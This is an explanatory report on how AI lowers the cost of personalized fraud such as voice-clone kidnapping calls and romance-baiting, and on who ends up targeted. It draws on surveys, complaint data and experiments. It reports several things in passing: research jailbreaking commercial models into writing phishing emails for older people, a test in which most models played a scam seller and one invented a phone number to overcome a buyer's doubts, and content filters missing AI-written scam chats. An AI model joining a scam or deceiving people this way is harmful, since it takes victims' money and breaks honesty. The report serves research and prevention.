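# Who bears the harm when AI lowers the cost of personalized fraud

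## What is personalized fraud, and how is it counted?

Personalized fraud is fraud in which the criminal tailors the story, voice or conversation to one particular person. A caller may pose as the target's grandchild, bank or tax office, or a stranger may court the target online for months before asking for money. Such frauds are much older than the internet, but until recently each one took up at least one person's time, which limited how many people a criminal could pursue this way. Programs that clone voices and carry on conversations now do part of the work.

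On the morning of 14 May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro answered a call in Martinez, California, from an unfamiliar number. She described it in *The Worst Day of My Life* (2026), her written testimony for the Senate Aging Committee's hearing *The AI Deception Machine* (2026). A man asked whether her daughter had panic attacks. Then she heard her daughter's voice, crying and apologizing. The man said that her daughter had witnessed a cocaine deal and that a Mexican drug cartel was holding her, and he demanded $20,000 for her release. He kept Del Mastro on the phone for five and a half hours, and her husband joined her partway through. The couple drove from shop to shop and made four transfers to Mexico, of $2,000, $500, $1,700 and $1,200. When they rang their daughter, she was at work and knew nothing about it.

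It is unclear where the voice came from. *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (Good Morning America) does not settle the question, and police were still investigating in October, according to *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026). A victim can usually judge a voice only by ear. The caller tailored more than the voice to Del Mastro. He answered her excuses as she made them and lowered his demand to what the couple had in their accounts.

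The criminals passed off a voice as her daughter's, so the call was also impersonation fraud, in which the criminal poses as a relative, company, bank or public body the victim trusts. Employees fall for it at work too. In 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) after a video call. Arshad recounts that everyone who appeared to be a colleague on the call was fake.

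Totals for impersonation fraud include a good deal of fraud that is not personalized. A text message demanding an unpaid road toll, for example, uses the name of a real toll programme, but the same wording can be sent to any driver. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the main US consumer-protection agency, cited such messages as one reason reports of government impostors rose by 40 percent in 2025.

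In romance fraud, the criminal feigns a romantic relationship to obtain money. In romance-baiting, which older sources call "pig butchering", the criminal uses romance or friendship to draw the victim into a fake investment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes cryptocurrency investment fraud in a way that closely matches romance-baiting. The scammers make contact by text, social media, advertisement or dating app and soon move the conversation to a messaging platform. They steer the victim to a fake trading site, show invented profits and offer loans to encourage larger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw money, they demand taxes and fees, and then disappear.

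### The five stages

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, divides a scam into three stages: contact, engagement and a request for payment. Bagdoyan (2026) explained these stages to a congressional committee in *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams*. Including what the criminal has to do before contact and after payment, a scam has five stages: finding a person, making contact, building trust, obtaining payment and moving the money.

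Finding someone can be as simple as buying a list of phone numbers. Tailoring a story to them takes more information, such as a relative's name, a sign of loneliness or wealth, or a recording of a voice. Arshad notes that scammers can take voice recordings from Instagram and TikTok videos. Contacting the target is easier, and criminals can start the deception at this stage by falsifying the number that the phone displays. The Independent reported that Sharon Brightwell, a Florida woman, lost $15,000 after a call that seemed to come from her daughter's number, in what sounded like her daughter's voice.

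Building trust has taken the most human time. It can last for months in a romance fraud and for hours in an emergency call. Del Mastro could have ended the fraud at any moment by ringing her daughter, so the caller stayed on the line, listened for every sound and threatened her when she fell silent. The $5,400 works out at a little under $1,000 for each hour of the call, but at least two men spoke at different points, and the figure doesn't account for any other calls that failed. The long frauds need far more labour. The FBI says that criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams and use victims of human trafficking as forced labour.

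Getting the payment also takes a lot of talking. Del Mastro's caller told her which shops to try, forbade her to speak inside one of them and asked for photographs of the receipts. Other criminals talk victims through using a payment app, or have them buy gift cards and read out the numbers.

Moving the money can require someone to act in person. Cash transfers to Mexico were ready for collection within ten minutes, but somebody had to collect them. In what the FBI calls gold courier scams, a person comes to the victim to pick up cash or precious metals. About 725 complaints of this type in 2025 totaled $311.8 million, or about $430,000 each. Victims also move some of the money themselves, and the FBI's definition of confidence and romance fraud covers people tricked into laundering money as well as people who send their own. AI can therefore save the most labor in the conversations that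 build trust and coach victims through payment, while couriers still have to collect in person.

### Exposure, susceptibility, money lost and harm

Headlines about who "falls for" fraud tend to conflate four things. Exposure is how often fraudsters approach a person. Susceptibility is the chance that a person goes along with the fraud once approached. Money lost is the amount taken from the victim. Harm is everything the victim suffers as a result, including debt, fear and damaged relationships.

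An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A town has three streets with 1,000 residents each. In one year, fraudsters phone some of the residents once each, and all the victims on a given street lose the same amount.

| Street | Residents phoned | Share of those phoned who go along | Victims | Loss per victim | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 900 | 2% | 18 | $500 | $9,000 |
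| Birch | 300 | 10% | 30 | $400 | $12,000 |
| Cedar | 200 | 5% | 10 | $20,000 | $200,000 |

Fraudsters approach Ash Street most, deceive Birch Street most often and take the most from Cedar Street, so a headline could truthfully call any of the three the hardest hit. The town's average loss is about $3,800, though no victim lost that amount. The table also doesn't show who suffers most. If the victims on Cedar Street each have a million dollars in savings and those on Birch Street live from one payday to the next, losing $400 on Birch Street may do more damage than losing $20,000 on Cedar Street.

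Surveys find that far more people encounter scams than lose money to them. GASA's *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026), a study of 3,110 adults by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, found that 82 percent had encountered a scam in the past year, 43 percent had interacted with a scammer and 9 percent had lost money or data. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a poll of 5,173 adults, found that 41 percent faced an attempted scam at least daily, while 6 percent had personally lost money to one in 2025. Half the losses reported to Gallup were $500 or less, but a few very large ones raised the average to $5,578.

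The 6 percent depends on both exposure and susceptibility. When one group has a higher share of victims than another, we cannot tell from the figure alone whether fraudsters approach its members more or persuade them more easily. A person's susceptibility also varies with the scam. Someone who deletes every fake toll message may still act at once on a call that imitates their daughter sobbing.

Harm is the hardest of the four to infer from a dollar figure. One woman whose household already relied on food pantries told Gallup's interviewers that the $100 she lost could have paid for food or a month's petrol. Del Mastro lost $5,400, close to the average loss, yet she told senators months later that she remained "completely traumatized", as Fox News reported in *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026).

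### Where the numbers come from

Figures on fraud come from three kinds of source, and each misses some victims. Complaint data, which cover reports filed with an authority, miss people who complained elsewhere or not at all. Victim surveys, which ask a sample of people whether anyone has defrauded them, miss those who never discovered the fraud or will not admit to it. Bank and payment records miss victims who handed over cash or gold, and those who never told their bank, because a transfer that a customer made willingly looks like any other.

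In Gallup's sample, 55 percent of scams reached a bank or other financial institution, while 13 percent reached the FTC or federal law enforcement. Banks therefore hear of many cases that are missing from official complaint data, but Gallup notes that the banks' reports usually do not reach the national systems.

A survey can include victims who never report the fraud, but its estimate is less precise. Gallup multiplied the share of adults who said that a scammer had taken money from them in 2025 (5.8 percent) by the adult population (about 267 million) and by their average loss ($4,371) to get roughly $68 billion. Only 472 respondents told Gallup about a scam anywhere in their household, and a few large losses account for much of the average, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. Gallup also asked each respondent about only the costliest scam in the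 household, and its total excludes scams against children and teenagers.

One of the two main U.S. complaint systems is the Consumer Sentinel Network, a database that the FTC shares with law-enforcement agencies. In 2025 it received 3 million fraud reports with $15.9 billion in losses, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Impostor scams were the most common type, with over a million reports and $3.5 billion in losses, but investment scams caused larger losses, at $7.9 billion. The reports come directly from consumers and from nearly 180 outside sources, including state attorneys general, the postal inspectors and the money-transfer firms MoneyGram and Western Union. The FTC does not verify them.

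The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints about all kinds of internet crime, including ransomware, stolen data and stalking as well as fraud. In 2025 it received 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion. What the FBI calls cyber-enabled fraud made up 45 percent of the complaints and 85 percent of the losses, or $17.7 billion. Over $3 billion of that came from business email compromise, in which criminals trick staff or suppliers into redirecting payments, so part of the loss fell on firms rather than households.

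The two systems also overlap, because IC3 is one of the outside sources that feed Sentinel. Adding the FTC's $15.9 billion to the FBI's $20.9 billion therefore counts some losses twice.

Changes in who contributes data also complicate comparisons between years. Sentinel's fraud reports rose from 2.6 million in 2024 to 3 million in 2025, when the network also gained 70 data sources, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). New sources may add few reports, as Microsoft, MoneyGram and Western Union together sent only 60,000 in 2025. But the new sources included transport and toll authorities, and toll messages helped push up reports of government impostors that year, so some of that increase may come from the new reporting route.

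The official categories also don't match the kinds of fraud that people recognize. IC3 analysts read each person's account and assign it a single crime type; complainants don't choose from a list of scam types. IC3's confidence and romance category covers family and friendly relationships as well as romantic ones, and explicitly includes the "grandparent" scheme, so fraud by a false grandson is counted with fraud by a false fiancé. The FTC discusses romance scams under impostor scams. A romance-baiting victim who lost savings on a fake trading site could appear in the FBI's tables under investment fraud, with no record of the courtship. Del Mastro's call would fit both confidence fraud and the FBI's definition of extortion, which covers threats of physical harm, but it could be counted only once.

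At least 13 US agencies work against scams, but they share no single definition of one. In 2023 a working group convened by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, defined a scam as "deception or manipulation intended to achieve financial gain", which would include failed attempts. The FTC has used "scam" and "fraud" interchangeably for decades. Bagdoyan told Congress that the GAO wants a common definition, partly because a national estimate depends on one. The FBI replied that agencies work under different laws and that it cannot make the others adopt a shared definition.

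The count depends on the definition. In Gallup's survey, 24 percent of adults said a scammer had deceived them into losing money at some point in adult life. AARP (2026), the advocacy group for older Americans, also counted people whose sensitive information had been obtained and used fraudulently, and its figure was 38 percent. AARP's sample was smaller, at 1,696 adults, and its questions differed, so the definition may not explain the whole gap. Del Mastro counts as a victim under both definitions, but a driver whose card details were copied at a petrol pump counts only under AARP's.

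## What does AI make cheaper, and how well does it deceive?

Most of the work in a long fraud is conversation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, conducted between 2022 and 2025, and with five victims. The insiders were 115 low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 others, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff contacted targets and won their trust. The remaining 13 percent took the victims' money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed everyone else.

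The 87 percent do written, repetitive, scripted work, which suits large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers therefore describe 87 percent of scam labor as ready for automation. That is a judgment about what AI could do, based on the staffing of one division. The interviews and police reports show much less automation in practice, and the amount varies by stage.

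### Finding and contacting people

People publish many of the facts that a criminal needs to tailor a story. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested fraudulent emails that a language model wrote from public social-media data. Participants rated the emails as realistic, and the more personal an email seemed, the less suspicious they found it (a correlation of −0.49 across 35 emails). But they were rating examples, not deciding whether to act on a message in their own inbox.

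INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) reports that criminals can make a convincing voice clone from ten seconds of audio, a figure from the cybersecurity company Group-IB. It also reports that sellers on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities, offer voice clones at affordable prices.

Scammers also learn about their targets by asking them. Workers in the compounds had to find out a target's job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations so their team could decide whether to continue. According to Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly assessment of online crime, criminals increasingly use AI voice chatbots to screen large numbers of victims before a human operator takes over. This may also change whom they think worth pursuing.

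AI's main advantage in making first contact is that it can write any number of different messages at almost no cost. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. They sent each person one to three emails, 268 in all, and 12 people (11 percent) clicked on a link in at least one. One of the 12, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had recently nearly lost money to a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. The commercial models' safeguards varied widely in how often they blocked requests for such emails.

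The trial shows that AI-written emails can get some older people to click. It doesn't show whether AI writes better fraudulent emails than people do, because the researchers sent no human-written emails for comparison, or whether older people click more than younger ones, because all the volunteers were older. Since 12 people clicked, the true rate among similar volunteers could plausibly be from about 6 to 18 percent. The trial also couldn't measure how many would have gone on to pay, because those who clicked reached a page that explained the study. However, the volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails and received several within a few days, so they may have been more careful than usual. The emails came from templates, one of which offered free coffee, so the trial is weak evidence about fraud that a criminal has tailored to one person.

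AI can write fraudulent messages, but sending them still takes phone numbers, accounts and hardware. Criminals load SIM cards by the hundred into SIM boxes, devices that hide where calls and texts come from. Their associates buy the cards in bulk in countries with loose registration rules and carry them to the places that house the devices. In October 2025, police arrested the members of a Latvian network that had rented out 40,000 SIM cards in about 1,200 SIM boxes. Europol reports that the service made it possible to create more than 49 million online accounts.

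### Winning trust in writing

Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long trial to test whether AI can build trust as well as a person can. The 22 people who completed it believed they were in a study of how people form relationships online. They chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' tactics, and the other was an AI that wrote short, informal messages at a human pace. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

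The AI persuaded 46 percent of the participants (ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18 percent (four people). Participants also gave the AI higher trust scores and sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. One described its company as "almost addictive". Some participants wondered during the week whether they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them decided that their partner was human. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one.

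A gap of six people is small, and several features of the trial could have widened or narrowed it. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and most participants came from a university community. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so the apps may account for some of the difference. The human partners lacked the months of practice that working scammers have. Participants had agreed to keep chatting every day, whereas the target of a real scam can stop replying. Installing a free app is much easier than sending money, so the 46 percent figure doesn't show how many people would pay. The trial also used AI models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are far more capable.

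*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with real money. Each of 2,888 online participants received a £1 bonus and, after a text conversation, could donate any part of it to Save the Children. In these conversations, 1,528 participants talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and 1,019 talked to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The other 341 participants chatted about something unrelated.

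Compared with those 341, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and its donors gave more each. Donations are stronger evidence than a survey of opinions would be, because Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found no sign that AI's effect on people's attitudes predicted its effect on what they did.

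The donation experiment was very different from fraud. The AI was raising money lawfully for a well-known charity, and the participants, who had volunteered for paid online research, could lose at most a pound that the researchers had just given them. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered them a new chance to donate and found no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers. But a criminal making a single fake emergency call needs the effect to last only until the payment goes through.

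Some of the AI's advantage may not carry over to impersonation. In related experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to short replies at a human pace, it did no better than debaters who had received eight hours of coaching. A fraudster posing as a lover or a grandson can't send 300 words in under a second without arousing suspicion. The AI in the WhatsApp trial wrote at a human pace and still did better than its rivals, so its lead probably had other causes. Participants praised it as a good listener, and its rivals were beginners.

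In the opinion experiments, people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether people felt that the partner had lied (r = 0.05), and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial content filters, from Google, OpenAI and Meta, on 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations that an AI had written for the test. None of the filters correctly identified any of them. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8 percent of the conversations, but always for the wrong reason, such as mistaking friendly teasing for harassment. Meta's filter caught 97.6 percent of a set of invented tax scams, which included threats, but the early weeks of romance-baiting consist mostly of kind messages. Google's and OpenAI's filters look mainly for abusive language, so their failure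 doesn't show that romance-baiting is undetectable. The researchers suggest looking for patterns over a whole conversation, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments.

In the compounds, workers mostly use AI as an assistant. Researchers asked 34 insiders about it from late 2024 onwards, and all of them reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish their wording, translate messages and draft replies, so someone who speaks no Spanish or Arabic can court a victim in either language. Brief video calls with a swapped face were also routine. Fewer than 35 percent of the insiders described trials of greater automation, such as one worker using AI to keep up several conversations at once, and none reported an AI running the whole trust-building stage.

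The insiders said the main reason was that forced labor still cost less than paying for AI models by the message. The researchers expect this to change as AI prices fall and police raids make large compounds riskier to run. They found most of their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, so they may know less about the newest or best-hidden operations.

### Recognizing a cloned voice

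In an emergency call, the voice has to convince at once, without a week of messages beforehand. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, played 1,290 listeners pairs of recordings in the voices of 100 public figures and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The recordings averaged about 12 seconds. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, had earlier asked 304 listeners the same question, using shorter recordings of 220 volunteers. The table gives the share of "same person" answers, as an average over all answers for the public figures and as the median listener's share for the volunteers.

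| Recordings played | Public figures (1,290 listeners) | Volunteers (304 listeners) |
|---|---|---|
| One person, both recordings real | 69% | 100% |
| One person, one recording cloned | 59% | 83% |
| Two different people, both recordings real | 26% | 11% |

In both experiments, listeners were more doubtful when a voice was cloned, but they still accepted the clone in most of their answers. The genuine recordings of public figures came from different interviews and podcasts, which may be why listeners often thought one real person was two different people.

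It is harder to say whether listeners detect fakes better when they know the speaker well, as a parent knows a child. In 78 percent of the judgments on public figures, the listener did not correctly name the speaker. Tang and Groh cite earlier research in which familiar listeners were better at recognizing that two different-sounding recordings came from one person. That skill could help a mother notice a fake, or it could lead her to excuse its flaws. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 studies of how well people tell real voices from fake ones. Many found accuracy between 60 and 80 percent, but in one, participants recognized the cloned voice of a professor they knew as fake in only 37 percent of cases. A professor's voice is less familiar than a daughter's, so this result does not settle whether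 a parent would do better.

People also do poorly when researchers ask them directly whether a voice is real. In the study by Barrington and colleagues, another 300 listeners correctly identified 61 percent of clones and 67 percent of real voices, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that clones could sound as real as human voices to 50 listeners, but they had first removed breaths and stray noises from all the recordings, which took away some of the clues.

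In the small experiment that most closely resembles a fraudulent call, *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the openings of 16 scam calls, half with AI voices and half with human ones. The participants were right 37.5 percent of the time. Most participants took six of the eight AI recordings for human and five of the eight human recordings for AI. The AI voices were stock voices, so the experiment didn't test whether people can recognize an imitation of a relative's voice. Training doesn't reliably help people detect AI voices. It improved accuracy in one of the studies that Gohsen and colleagues reviewed, but the brief training in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* did not.

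These listeners all judged short clips in safety, whereas Del Mastro heard what seemed to be her own daughter sobbing while the caller threatened her. When Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 participants a simple memory task as they listened, it did not generally make them worse at spotting fakes, but a memory task does little to reproduce the fear such a call causes. Researchers could hardly recreate one ethically, so the experiments may well underestimate how often a cloned voice succeeds when the story around it is frightening. Calls of this kind seem to be spreading. INTERPOL has seen a rise over two years in fake kidnappings in which criminals use AI-generated images and videos of the supposed hostage.

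### Getting the money and moving it

Experienced people still handle large payments. The insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers hand a victim over to senior specialists once the victim trusts them, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of effort. The specialists have to improvise, read the victim's mood and answer objections as they arise. The researchers expect people to keep this job even if AI takes over the earlier conversations. Europol reports that AI already writes conversation scripts for call-center workers and helps criminals with code. AI may save them little on fake trading sites, which were already cheap. One trafficking survivor had heard that a copy cost a little over $200.

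For small sums, AI may be able to manage the whole scam conversation. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested ten commercial language models by asking each to play a seller who offers a free item on an online marketplace and collects a delivery fee. In 1,200 test conversations, eight of the models played the part almost every time, and one, Grok, refused every time. When a model played the seller, the buyer paid in 73 percent of conversations, usually by the third turn. In 472 conversations, the model's own text identified the deal as a scam, which usually ended the attempt.

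The test is better evidence that the models will take part in a scam than of how many real shoppers would pay, and a delivery scam needs little tailoring. The result still matters for cost, because a fraud that brings in a few dollars barely covers a worker's time. Replacing the worker with AI therefore affects its profits far more than those of a romance-baiting scheme that takes someone's savings.

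Moving stolen money depends more on specialist services than on AI. Europol says criminals make cryptocurrency harder to trace by moving it between networks through "bridges", software that also has legitimate users. They still need physical exchange desks to turn cryptocurrency into cash. INTERPOL describes scam centers in Southeast Asia that buy fraud tools from groups in Eastern Europe and pay networks in South Asia to launder the proceeds. AI could help criminals open accounts. Dark-web sellers offer invented identities packaged with AI-generated video and cloned voices, and INTERPOL warns that convincing clones can get past identity checks.

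### How much have criminals automated?

INTERPOL and Europol describe the most advanced uses of AI differently. INTERPOL states that AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, "can autonomously plan and execute entire fraud schemes". Its example comes from a threat report by Anthropic, which develops such systems. The steps it lists include breaking into computer systems, choosing valuable data, calculating a ransom and writing the ransom note. These are hacking and extortion, and they involve no long conversation to win someone's trust. Europol calls AI agents a "developing driver" of crime, and says criminals already use generative AI, which produces text, images and speech, to expand their operations. The insiders' accounts fit Europol's description better.

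INTERPOL also reports that fraud with AI is an estimated 4.5 times more profitable than fraud without it. The estimate comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. It doesn't show how much of the extra profit is due to AI, because the most successful groups may also be the most likely to buy AI tools.

Nobody can tell how many scam messages AI wrote just by reading them. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) analyzed scam texts from Reddit but could not estimate AI's share, because it could not distinguish AI-written texts from human-written ones. Recipients probably can't tell them apart either.

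## Who becomes worth targeting when the cost falls?

Even partial automation can change whom a criminal finds worth pursuing. Each conversation costs the fraudster money whether or not the target pays, so the people who pay must cover the cost of those who don't. Suppose a share d of the people engaged will pay, each payer loses G on average, and each conversation costs C. The average conversation then brings in d × G, so the fraud is profitable only when d × G is greater than C, which means d must be greater than C/G.

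The table shows this calculation for two invented groups, one better off than the other. Each figure is the share of people the fraudster engages who must pay for the fraud to break even.

| Average loss per payer | Conversation costs $100 | Conversation costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (better-off group) | 5% | 0.05% |
| $200 (poorer group) | 50% | 0.5% |

Both thresholds fall a hundredfold. Suppose 8 percent of each group would pay. At $100 a conversation, the fraudster makes $60 on average from each better-off person called and loses $84 on each poorer one, so only the better-off get calls. At $1 a conversation, the average profits are $159 and $15, so the poorer group gets calls too. The poorer group's exposure therefore grows more in proportion, although each of its victims loses less than a better-off victim does.

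Skeptical people are in a similar position. If 1 percent of them would pay $2,000, a scammer takes in an average of $20 per conversation, which is a loss if each conversation costs $100 and a profit if it costs $1.

The cost of getting started has also protected speakers of small languages. Before the first conversation, a gang has to find people who speak the language, write scripts and imitate local banks. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, a 2025 paper about attacks on software, values an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the up-front cost, and the same formula fits this case. If setting up in a new language costs $50,000 and each conversation earns $5 (both figures invented), the gang needs 10,000 conversations to break even. A small language community may not provide that many. A program that can already converse in the language removes much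 of the up-front cost.

Poorer people already face fraud, because a mass text message costs almost nothing to send and fraudsters send it to everyone. The prediction is that fraudsters will start to hold long, tailored conversations with people who until now received only the mass messages.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared tailored phishing emails from a human expert with emails from an AI. The expert's emails succeeded with 54.2 percent of recipients and took 30 minutes each, while the AI's succeeded with 53.8 percent and took one minute. The researchers assumed that some successful emails would each earn $136, and they tested several rates at which this would happen. At the middle rate, the expert lost $31.10 an hour and the AI made $65.70. At the lowest rate, the AI also lost money, $11.20 an hour, unless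 the operation used cheaper labor abroad. The researchers note that the largest profits may last only until people and companies adapt.

Conversations cost even less in the delivery-fee test described above. *I Do Intend to Deliver* reports a total cost of $18.12 for 1,200 conversations, or about 1.5 cents per conversation with both sides included. One person paying the $35 fee would cover the cost of roughly 2,300 conversations. But the $18.12 doesn't include a marketplace account or any means of moving the money.

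The same test included a skeptical buyer, who would not pay a stranger without some sign of a real person who could be found. This buyer paid in 21 percent of the conversations in which the seller went along with the fraud, compared with 87 to 92 percent for three less guarded buyers. One model, Kimi, invented a phone number in 16 conversations to overcome the objection, and the buyer paid in all 16. The buyers were also AI models, so these rates are weak evidence of how people would behave. But the invented phone numbers show that a seller with no identity to offer can make one up at no extra cost, which weakens one of the checks that careful people rely on.

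### Why scammers say they are from Nigeria

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used a similar model to explain why so many older scam emails mentioned Nigeria, when the country was already notorious for scams and the senders could easily have named another. Of the scam emails examined in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012), 51 percent named Nigeria as the source of the promised fortune and another 34 percent named some other West African country. Herley argues that the email costs almost nothing to send, but each reply starts a long and expensive correspondence. An absurd story puts off people who would grow suspicious later and waste the scammer's time. A more plausible email would bring more replies, and even more victims, but less profit.

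Herley counts G after subtracting the cost of the conversation, so his threshold is C/(G + C), which is the same condition in different notation. He also accounts for the fraudster's ability to guess who will pay, which the simple version leaves out. In one of his examples, 1 percent of people would pay, a success earns nine times what a failure costs, and the fraudster, given one payer and one non-payer, ranks the payer higher 90 percent of the time. Engaging everyone would lose him far more than he gained. His best strategy is to engage 34 percent of the payers and 1.3 percent of everyone else. In a population of 100,000, he would find 340 victims, waste about 1,300 conversations, and never contact 660 people who would have paid.

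If each conversation in Herley's example cost a hundredth as much and nothing else changed, the fraudster's best strategy would be to engage about 98 percent of the people who would pay and more than 60 percent of everyone else. Victims would rise from 340 to about 980, slightly less than threefold, while the number of people drawn into a conversation would rise about fortyfold, from around 1,600 to over 60,000. The new victims would be the people who had looked least promising to the fraudster, who are likely to include the skeptical and the hard to read. Herley notes that if conversation cost nothing, fraudsters would have little reason to be selective.

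Scammers using AI would also have little reason to tell an absurd story. In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023), security expert Bruce Schneier and computer scientist Barath Raghavan argue that the labor of persuading people limits human-run scams more than the number of replies does. A scammer who can run thousands of conversations at once can use a subtler story that attracts far more people. In the *Complex Systems* podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar said that people who felt safe because they would never fall for the Nigerian prince scam can no longer assume they are safe.

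Herley inferred his explanation from the emails, without asking any scammers or seeing their accounts, and scammers who copied one another's templates would produce the same pattern. Scams that involve expensive conversations also don't always need an absurd opening. Romance-baiting opens with friendly messages, and the workers screen people afterwards. This is still consistent with the screening argument, which requires only that fraudsters drop unpromising people early, by whatever method.

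In an example in Herley's paper, 34 percent of potential victims are worth engaging. If the potential victims split into 20 equal groups, each of which falls only for its own kind of story, that share drops to about 2 percent, because each story has so few potential victims that the wasted conversations outweigh the takings. The variety of people's languages, worries and circumstances has therefore protected them. A program that can change its story to suit whoever answers would erode that protection, because one operation could treat the 20 groups as a single pool.

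### Moving the money may be the real limit

Lowering the cost of conversation helps a fraudster only if he can collect the money. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, a later paper by Herley, argues that C must include the cost of turning access into cash, which he considers much harder than it looks. Banks can often reverse transfers, so criminals use money mules, who receive stolen money in their own accounts and pass it on, sometimes without knowing its source. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) concluded that the bottleneck in online fraud was recruiting mules, not stealing passwords.

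Unlike the victim of a stolen password, the victim of personalized fraud sends the money willingly and may not discover the deception for weeks, so a mule's account could last longer. Many of these frauds still need such an account. Westmore and Owen (2025), in *Following the Fraud*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, traced £7.2 million that left known mule accounts at Lloyds Bank in eight weeks of 2024. Nearly 28 percent of the money that came in was gone within 15 minutes, and another 25 percent within the hour. About 60 percent of the accounts were more than a year old, which suggests that criminals prefer established customers' accounts to new ones, and a chatbot can't create an old account. The data come from a single bank, which also funded the research, and cover only the mule accounts it had caught.

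This limit protects poorer people if each payment carries a flat cost, but it barely protects them if the cost is a percentage of the payment. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each payment uses up an account worth $250. A victim who loses $200 is then never worth pursuing, even if conversation is free, while one who loses $2,000 still is. If a launderer instead takes 30 percent of each payment, the $200 victim yields $140, and at $1 a conversation the fraud breaks even when about 0.7 percent of people pay.

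*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), a paper on fraud against online platforms, assumes that each additional account for cashing out needs its own investment, with no savings at scale. This flat cost is a premise of the paper's model, not a measurement.

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) simulates scammers who have 50 mule accounts and talk to both real victims and decoy chatbots. When a decoy gets the details of an account, the scammers have to abandon it. Making conversation eight times cheaper raised their average payoff per conversation by more than a third, but the accounts ran out after 543 conversations instead of 758 because the scammers stayed longer with the decoys. In all 16 runs that varied the operation's scale or cost, the mule accounts ran out first. The researchers attribute this to their settings, which gave the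 defenders 1,000 email identities and the scammers no way to replace a lost account. The simulation shows how a shortage of accounts would reduce the benefit of cheaper conversation, but it doesn't show that criminals face such a shortage.

Some evidence suggests that mule accounts are becoming easier to get. KELA (2026), a security company, describes a market in which criminals rent mule networks, and suppliers increasingly open accounts with stolen or invented identities and AI assistance instead of recruiting people. According to Biometric Update's *BioCatch puts spotlight on money mule problem, biometric solution*, 257 financial firms that use BioCatch's fraud-detection software reported almost 2 million mule accounts in 2024, or nearly 8,000 each on average. Both companies sell protection against the problem they describe. The BioCatch figure is also hard to interpret, since a large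 number of closed accounts could mean that criminals can get them easily or that they use them up quickly. Data on mule account prices over time would be better evidence, but none of these studies provides it.

For small sums, fraudsters can also avoid bank accounts by asking for gift cards, which have no such flat cost. Limits on moving money therefore seem most likely to hold back frauds that depend on bank transfers.

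### Why not just pursue richer people?

A criminal who saves money on conversation does not have to use the savings to target poorer people. If he has only enough accounts to receive 100 payments a month, he makes more from 100 payments of $2,000 than from 100 of $200. He can then use the cheaper conversations to search through more people for wealthy ones, and the screening chatbots that Europol describes fit that use.

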